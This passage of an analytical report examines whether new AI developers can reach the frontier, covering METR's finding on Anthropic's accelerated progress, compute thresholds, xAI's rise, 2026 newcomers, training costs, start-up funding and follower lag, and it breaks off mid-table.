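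METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and its November 2026 report superseded the company's earlier finding. The report's main result, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

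METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has since accepted that it has crossed its threshold.

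There are several reasons to treat the doubling with care:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.
- The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.
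- The scores cover well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much.
- Staff using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, on average. The models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff were overestimating or most of the extra output did not turn into better models.

The most important qualification for a start-up is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If other developers also sped up, at least some of the gains are not confined to one company. But those developers are mostly other leaders, and METR did not study whether a start-up with a weaker model gets the same benefit.

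There is therefore good evidence that a leader has sped up, but much weaker evidence that newcomers can't keep pace. If they can't, they may have little time to catch up. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The 10th percentile estimate for SSI is November 2027.

### Whether a different method could overtake the leaders

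The start-ups can reply that speeding up the present method won't help if that method has a ceiling. Today's leading models learn mainly from text and other data produced by people. If this approach stops improving, the leaders' tools and experience would lose much of their value, and a company that has spent years on a better approach could overtake them.

David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, calls human data a fossil fuel. At Ineffable he is building systems that learn from their own experience instead, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. LeCun doesn't think anyone will build human-level AI on large language models. AMI is working on "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change, and success at this would barely show on a leaderboard of text tasks. The 2039 date for AMI may partly result from using the wrong test.

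FutureSearch answers that every prediction of a plateau in language models has so far been wrong. It accepts that the bet on a different method is coherent, but thinks it would succeed only in a narrow set of futures, where AI becomes hugely disruptive but takes more than ten years to do so. The leaders could also copy a successful new method, as DeepMind and Google did after GPT-3, and they now have far more computing power. A start-up would have to keep its method secret long enough to build a lead, and SSI's silence helps it do this.

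A different method may not lead to an early release either. The Information reports that in late 2025, Sutskever expected an AI that can learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

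## Which developers have reached the frontier since GPT-4

By mid-2025, eleven developers besides OpenAI had trained a model with at least 1e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Under that test, the 2025 estimate came true early and for several developers. Far fewer developers pass the stricter tests, and the clearest case is xAI, which released Grok-3 in February 2025.

### Developers that passed a compute test by 2025

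The table shows each developer's first model to reach 1e25 FLOP and the date the developer announced it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no model on Epoch's list, so their rows use a relative test. Their compute figures come from the models Epoch used to check its estimating method. The largest run at the time was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5.0e25 FLOP.

| Developer | Model | Announced | FLOP | Epoch's confidence | Test passed |
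|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI, a US start-up | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0e25 | High | 1e25 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Low | 1e25 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2e25 | High | 1e25 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1e25 | Low | 1e25 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6e25 | Low | 1e25 |
| Aramco, the Saudi oil company | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1e25 | Low | 1e25 |
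| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0e24 | Known | Within two orders of magnitude of the largest run |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8e25 | High | 1e25 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | High | 1e25 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0e25 | High | 1e25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9e24 | Known | Within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5e25 | High | 1e25 |
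| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1e25 | High | 1e25 |

Microsoft was one of the four "Frontier AI labs" of April 2023, but it has no row in the table. Epoch reviewed Microsoft's releases closely and listed none at 1e25 FLOP.

Epoch marks 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. The speculative ones are all for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so no newcomer's place in the table depends on one. Eight of the 10 have no number. For o3, for example, Epoch reasons only that OpenAI had enough chips and probably started from a model at least as good as GPT-4o.

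Several newcomers passed the threshold only narrowly, though. Aramco and Huawei are 10% above it and Inflection is exactly on it, so a small error would remove any of them from the list. Zhipu and Mistral started just as close to the threshold but later trained larger models, at 3.6e25 and 2.1e25 FLOP.

Metaculus also appears to have been slow to recognise a Chinese developer. Its question about a Chinese model with 2.1e24 FLOP resolved on 28 May 2024, but Zhipu had already announced GLM-4 in January, and Epoch estimates that GLM-4 used almost six times that much compute.

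### xAI and Grok-3

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and announced the company in July. Seventeen months after incorporation, xAI released Grok-2, which was trained with more compute than GPT-4. Grok-3 came out 23 months after incorporation. Epoch estimates that it was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4 and nine times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Both Grok estimates are high-precision, although they rely partly on statements by xAI and Musk.

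Inflection and Mistral were also young companies, and both passed 1e25 FLOP before xAI did, but xAI is the better example because it went on to lead. Grok-3 was the largest known training run, and its successor, Grok 4, ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, ahead of o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI did not exist when the GPT-4 project began, and it passed both the compute tests and the rank test in under two and a half years.

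Grok-3 also made the relative test much harder for other developers to meet. Before it came out, every language model on Epoch's list was within a factor of five of the largest training run. Afterwards, a model needed 4.6e25 FLOP to be within a factor of ten, and Llama 3.1 405B, GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro all used less.

The models with published compute estimates that still qualified in mid-2025 were OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4e25 FLOP; two Anthropic models, whose estimates are speculative; Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training; and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which barely qualified. Google's newest models probably qualified too, but Epoch has no estimates for them. By this measure, xAI joined a group of about five developers, and Zhipu and ByteDance no longer qualified as a result.

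xAI did not stay in front. By November 2026 its best score was about 20 points below tenth place on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Arrivals in 2026

The strongest newcomer of 2026 was Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up that released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the model scored 57, third overall and one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The top three models came from three companies and were three points apart. Six developers had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

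Other Chinese developers were close behind. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a small Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters scored 52. The best models from Zhipu (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (1.7 trillion) scored 53.

Artificial Analysis replaced this version of the index in the autumn, so a score from July can't be compared with one from late October. The table therefore gives the leader's score from about the same time as each model's.

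| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July | 51 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 57 | 60 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 12 October | 50 | 59 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | Mid-October | 30 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October | 46 | 58 |

Moonshot fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12 partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October. The 3-point gap, for the best open-weight model, was measured under the previous version, and the 12-point gap under version 5.

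Tests with private questions or private answers now make up 60% of the index. The gap may have widened because some developers had tuned their models to the public tests, knowingly or not, or because the new version gives more weight to subjects where these models are weak. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two explanations could both be true, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish between them.

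**Meta** made the boldest claims. It had already passed 1e25 FLOP in 2024, so its 2026 models would at most return it to the frontier. *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Muse Wonder "brings us to the frontier". *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, said the models were competitive with the best in the world and particularly strong at personal and professional work done by AI agents. It also notes that independent tests had yet to confirm this.

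In independent tests, Meta's model was competitive but not the best at the work Meta emphasised. Muse Wonder Full was nine points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It had the highest score on GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests in the index. On AA-Briefcase, which tests the kind of professional work Wang had in mind, Muse Wonder scored 1659, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon but behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1678 and well behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1812.

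**The research start-ups** were much further back, with 30 for Reflection's Beam and about 25 for Thinking Machines' Inkling.

Nothing released in November changed this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the new models from Thinking Machines and Baidu as lower-cost. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small came 28th in a ranking for web design and programming based on users' votes. The highest-ranked newcomer was Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, in ninth place. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, had first listed it the week before.

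### Who holds the top five places

According to FutureSearch's essay on the start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI hold all of the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index. That was correct on 27 October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Google's best model was sixth with 50. A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users, and it took first place with 59, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports.

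Anthropic then regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61.

Neon ranks third if each model counts once, but it may have ranked lower on the full list, where Fable 5.2 held several places. The differences are small. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting, and that one step below it the leading models are tied at 62.

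Google's return matters little for the 2025 estimate, because Google isn't a new developer. No newcomer was in the top five in late October or the top ten in November.

Arena, a website that shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer, has a different top five. In the last full week of November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google had the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Meta therefore passes the top-five test only on Arena, while OpenAI passes it only on Artificial Analysis.

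Arena measures preference more than ability, and its ranks exaggerate the differences between models. Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488 points, 39 behind the leader. Under the usual rating formula, a 39-point gap means users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

### How many models will pass

These lists will grow, and the fixed thresholds will soon say very little about who is at the frontier. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the number of models under both kinds of compute test. Their medians are:

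| Year | Total over 1e25 FLOP by year's end | Total over 1e26 FLOP by year's end | New models within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% ranges are wide. For 2028 they are 103 to 306 models over 1e25 FLOP, 45 to 148 over 1e26, and 7 to 35 within one order of magnitude.

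Kumar and Manning first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assume 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute. They also assume the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total.

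The relative count stays flat because it doesn't depend on total compute. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of the year's training compute, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. The models within a factor of ten of it account for 90% of the compute, and if their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average about 39% of the largest run. Their number is then 0.90 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39), or about 14. If everyone's compute quadruples, each model becomes four times as large and the count remains about 14.

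More models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year because training runs keep growing. A run of 1e26 FLOP was exceptional in early 2025. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, a run that equals the largest when it is trained will be a tenth of the largest about 20 months later and a hundredth after about 40 months. The medians imply about 22 new models over 1e25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. The total includes models from earlier years, and because the yearly number rises by 8 to 10, the total grows at an increasing rate, though not exponentially.

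Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar conclusions by a slightly different method. Its median is 10 models over 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 80 by the start of 2028, where Kumar and Manning have 7 and 47. Epoch also gives two more extreme scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total over 1e26 FLOP by 2030 |
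|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, only one or two companies keep paying for the largest runs, and three models a year come close to the frontier. Even then, 61 models pass 1e26 FLOP, so that threshold would suggest that many developers had reached the frontier when the relative test would find almost none.

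Neither forecast counts developers, and Epoch leaves that for later work. Kumar and Manning come closest with their assumption about the share of all training compute that goes to the largest run. At most two developers can do a run that size if it takes half of the compute, but up to 20 can if it takes 5%. They gave more weight to the smaller shares because they expected more companies to enter the field, and they cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as evidence. Because they partly assumed that frontier training would spread, their forecast is weak evidence that it will.

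When the method was checked against the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count also fell within the 90% range. This is limited evidence of its accuracy, because it was fitted to data from the same years. Epoch's count of 33 models trained with over 1e25 FLOP by mid-2025 is a somewhat better check, and it is consistent with the forecast range of 32 to 64 by the end of that year.

### Whether 2025 was right

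| Test | Did a new developer pass by the end of 2025? | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | Yes, at least eight did | Inflection, November 2023 |
| 1e26 FLOP | Yes | xAI, February 2025 |
| Within two orders of magnitude of the largest run | Yes, many did | DeepSeek, May 2024 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | Yes | xAI, August 2024 |
| Top five on an index | Yes, if xAI counts as new | xAI, July 2025 |
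| Lag behind the leader | Yes, if xAI counts as new | xAI, which briefly led |

If we count developers from GPT-4 onward, the early estimate was right under every test, and xAI alone is enough to show this. The result doesn't depend on a generous threshold or a speculative compute figure.

The main objection is that xAI may not count as new. Manifold's question about top-performing models lists it among the established developers, and anyone forecasting after Grok-2's release could reasonably do the same. If xAI is excluded, the best candidate for 2025 is DeepSeek's R1, but the Manifold question's creator was unsure about it, and DeepSeek had much less compute than the leaders. The next clear case on an index is Kimi K3, which came out almost seven months after the end of 2025 and ranked third, when Manifold requires at least second.

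None of the six research start-ups founded since 2024 has reached the frontier. They had no model in the top five by the end of 2025, and the two that had released a model by November 2026 were more than 20 points short.

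## What it costs to enter in compute, money and staff

xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Five of the six research start-ups have raised more than that, so they could pay for a run of the size that led the field in 2025. It is much less clear that they can match whatever run leads by the time theirs is finished, or pay for everything a developer needs besides the run.

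### What a training run costs

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP in 2023, and the largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5e26. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or nearly 4x a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since 2020 at about 5x a year, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x.

Nobody has published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. If compute for the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026, but individual developers don't follow the trend closely. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception, according to Epoch AI.

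The cost of a training run depends on how one accounts for the chips, which a developer uses for a few months but which last for years. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. By that method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million, while buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those from the first method, which may partly explain why Meta's costs for OPT-175B implied as much as $115 million for a run of GPT-4's size.

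The same study found that costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 and projected a run costing $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost $490 million, more than the roughly $310 million that trend implies for mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the growth rate at 3.5x a year, at which costs would rise from Grok 4's level to about $3.2 billion by the start of 2027. A leading run today therefore probably costs between $1 billion and $3 billion.

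The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts also use as a unit of computing power, and multiplied this by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the chips' loss of value, gave the same total. But both calculations depend on the number of hours, which Epoch worked out from vague public statements by xAI.

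Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Grok 4 had already reached about that level a year earlier. The cost probably appears flat over that last year because data is missing, since a run can only set a record in the database if somebody has estimated its cost.

Reaching a fixed compute threshold is cheap by comparison. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $10 million and one of 1e26 FLOP about $100 million.

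### The full bill

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies, two of which had just published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
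| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. At these ratios, a developer whose final run costs $100 million should expect to spend between about $440 million and $1 billion in all. A follower can skip some experiments by copying what already works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Zhipu's share is not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models.

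Serving users costs extra. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on this in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and by 2025 it took about half of the company's computing capacity. xAI's accounts give an idea of the total for a newcomer that did reach the frontier. It lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, as AFP's *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026) reports, which implies operating costs of $9.6 billion, or nearly 20 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. (The accounts probably include the social network X, which xAI took over that year.)

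### How fast a newcomer has to grow

Suppose a newcomer has one fiftieth of the leader's training compute. If the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the newcomer's grows 20x, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year. The newcomer catches up after t years, where 4^t = 50, so t = ln 50 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.8 years.

| Newcomer's growth per year | Gap closes each year by a factor of | Time to reach a tenth of the leader's compute | Time to parity |
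|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1 (no change) | Never | Never |
| 10x | 2 | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 20x | 4 | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |

A newcomer whose compute grows only as fast as the leader's still eventually passes every fixed threshold. If it starts at 1e25 FLOP, it reaches 1e26 after 17 months, but by then a leader that started at 5e26 has reached 5e27.

A developer can grow its training runs 20x in one year from a small base, but keeping up that rate for 2.8 years would mean a run about 4,700 times as large as the first. Epoch finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so the newcomer's spending would have to grow only about 13x a year. If the leader's first run cost $490 million and the newcomer's about $10 million, each would be spending around $15 billion on a final run by the time the newcomer caught up.

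In practice, a developer's training compute grows in jumps. Grok-3 used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2 had six months earlier, after xAI brought 100,000 H100s online in four months. xAI's timing also helped. According to Epoch AI, every other frontier model available when Grok-3 came out had used about as much compute as GPT-4 or less, so the compute needed to match them had hardly risen in two years. Even then, Epoch judged Grok-3 only somewhat better than its best competitors and concluded that xAI got less out of its compute than OpenAI or Anthropic did. A newcomer that made the same jump while the leaders' compute was growing 5x a year would have a much harder time catching up.

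SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). If SSI started with a fiftieth of the leader's compute and the leader grew fivefold, SSI would end the year with a twenty-fifth. At those rates, it would need several more years to catch up. Its ability to keep growing that fast depends mainly on how much investors will commit to a company without revenue and how soon suppliers can deliver. Each tenfold increase also takes substantial engineering work, and failed runs are fairly common even at the leading labs.

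### What the start-ups have secured

SSI has raised about $8 billion, which FutureSearch breaks down into rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion. The joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) confirms the latest investment and an increase in compute "by an order of magnitude", but it doesn't give the amount invested. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports such as Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so SSI's total funding would cover about two months of that spending.

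Thinking Machines has the largest compute deal. It will deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, according to Nvidia. (Data centre capacity is usually measured in electrical power.) Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) says only the largest labs have approached a gigawatt, and reports that the companies declined to disclose the size of Nvidia's stake in Thinking Machines.

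Particle.news' *NVIDIA Invests in Thinking Machines, Pledges Gigawatt-Scale Vera Rubin Systems* cites an industry estimate that a gigawatt site can cost about $50 billion to build. The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership* reports that Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion before the Nvidia deal. Somebody else will have to pay for most of the construction, and the start-up will still have to find the money to use the site.

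Reflection rents its compute from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), it pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The full term would cost about $6.3 billion. FutureSearch says Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, including a round in March at a valuation of $25 billion, but in October Business Standard mentioned only talks to raise $2.5 billion at that valuation. If that round never closed, Reflection would have roughly $2 billion, or a little over a year's rent.

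Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX too, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That is more than eight times what Reflection pays, and SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's suppliers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the leaders' computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

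| Developer | Capacity | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Meta as a whole owned about 2.3 million chips, which it also uses to choose posts and advertisements. That was more than OpenAI rented, but a year later Meta still had no model near the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so compute alone isn't enough to produce a frontier model.

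OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 0.9 gigawatts for Thinking Machines, 0.29 for SSI and 0.12 for Reflection. Even if OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts in 2027 and then stopped growing, Thinking Machines would have about a thirteenth of its capacity, SSI a fortieth and Reflection a hundredth.

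A start-up can make up some of this shortfall by devoting more of its compute to research. SSI has no customers to serve, so it can use all its chips for research, while OpenAI uses about half of its chips to run products. That would halve SSI's disadvantage, leaving it with about a twentieth of OpenAI's research compute.

### Chips, power and export controls

Even a company with enough money may have to wait for chips. In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging (joining the parts of a chip together) and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Between the start of 2026 and May, the hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If SpaceX ended Reflection's lease, Reflection would have to find a replacement in that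 market. New sites don't help quickly, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

The shortage will eventually limit the leaders as well. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world total and keep growing at those relative rates, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. For the total to grow 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its annual capital spending every year, and that spending is already approaching $1 trillion.

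A newcomer that starts with a fiftieth of the leader's compute and grows it 10x a year would reach parity in 3.2 years if the leader's compute grows 3x a year, or in 5.6 years if it grows 5x. But the newcomer would be looking for chips in a market where two companies already used most of them.

Chinese developers face a further obstacle because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax and Zhipu trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That gap doesn't show how much the controls matter, since both companies also had far less money. Despite the controls, Moonshot reached third place on the Artificial Analysis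 index in July 2026.

### Experienced staff

Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed median pay of $330,000 a year. At that rate, Reflection's roughly 230 employees would cost about $76 million a year, or 4% of its rent for SpaceX's chips.

Few people have led a frontier training run, and labs compete hard to hire them. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, and that June SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. FutureSearch could verify only 2 people at SSI who had been senior staff at one of the three biggest labs. Its median forecast for August 2027 is 3 such people at SSI, 6 at Thinking Machines and 14 at Reflection.

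SSI has about 50 employees and seems to prefer staying small. A team that size is plausible, since GPT-3's core team had 25 people. But a company that small depends heavily on a few people, and any of the leading developers can afford to try to hire them away.

### Whether the market tends towards a few firms

High fixed costs favour large companies in most industries, and in AI the advantage may also be self-reinforcing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more compute. The companies with the most revenue can also reserve scarce capacity years in advance.

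*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a similar argument about data. In its mathematical model, competition depends on the ratio between how strongly data from use improve a developer's model and how quickly those data lose their value. This ratio was low when developers trained mostly on public text, so several firms could compete. Training on users' ratings and on model-generated data raises it, and above a critical value the market tends towards a natural monopoly. This result is theoretical, and the market doesn't look like a monopoly yet, since three companies are close together at the top of the current rankings.

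The market for using models has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from two equal firms to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", although the 2023 US merger guidelines classify anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

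New firms won customers over the same three years even though training costs rose sharply. They can do this with cheap models that are less capable than the best ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how many firms can afford the largest training runs.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, citing DeepSeek to argue that frontier training was never as expensive as investors believed. If so, entry is easier than the figures above imply, but also less profitable. Competition from open-weight models pushes prices towards the cost of running a model, which makes it hard for developers to recover what they spent on training. This would hurt a start-up that must raise billions for its next training run more than it would hurt Google or Meta, which have other income.

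Renting compute removes the need to buy a cluster, and Reflection would not have a model without it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) accepts that rented compute and open-weight models lower some barriers, but finds that developers still depend on advanced chips, large cloud companies and a great deal of capital. The company that rents compute to Reflection also owns a competing developer and has much larger customers.

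Nvidia is probably a newcomer's best hope for funding. It gains from having more customers that need very large numbers of chips, and it is likely to recover part of its investment through sales. Its known contribution to SSI so far is $5 billion, a tenth of the estimated cost of a gigawatt site. That is enough to take a start-up well past 1e26 FLOP, but matching the largest runs will require a backer willing to spend at least ten times as much.

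## How quickly followers match the leaders

By most measurements, the best followers are four to seven months behind the leaders, and some of those followers used about a tenth of the leaders' compute. A developer can therefore match the leader's models from half a year ago on a smaller budget. Matching the leader's current models is much harder, because the leader benefits from the same improvements and usually spends more.

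Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, so the results show fairly well how those newcomers did. The comparison doesn't separate new developers from established ones exactly, because OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models. The results are also little help in judging a start-up like SSI, which has published nothing to measure.

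### How to measure a lag

To measure a follower's lag, an analyst finds the date when the leader first reached the follower's current best score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Moonshot was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. An average over several months is more informative than a figure from a release day, when the lag is shortest.

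The scores also have wide error ranges. Kimi K2.6's score could be from 148 to 159, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 151 to 161, so the two may be equally good. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI dealt with this in May 2026 by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag between 1 January and 28 May 2026 was four months by that rule, and six months when they required the open-weight model's own score to be higher.

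Six months is probably the better figure. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress.

### Four to seven months, with exceptions

Epoch has also measured the lag for earlier years, for Chinese models and for a test of visual reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking skills in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

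| Followers and leaders | Test | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
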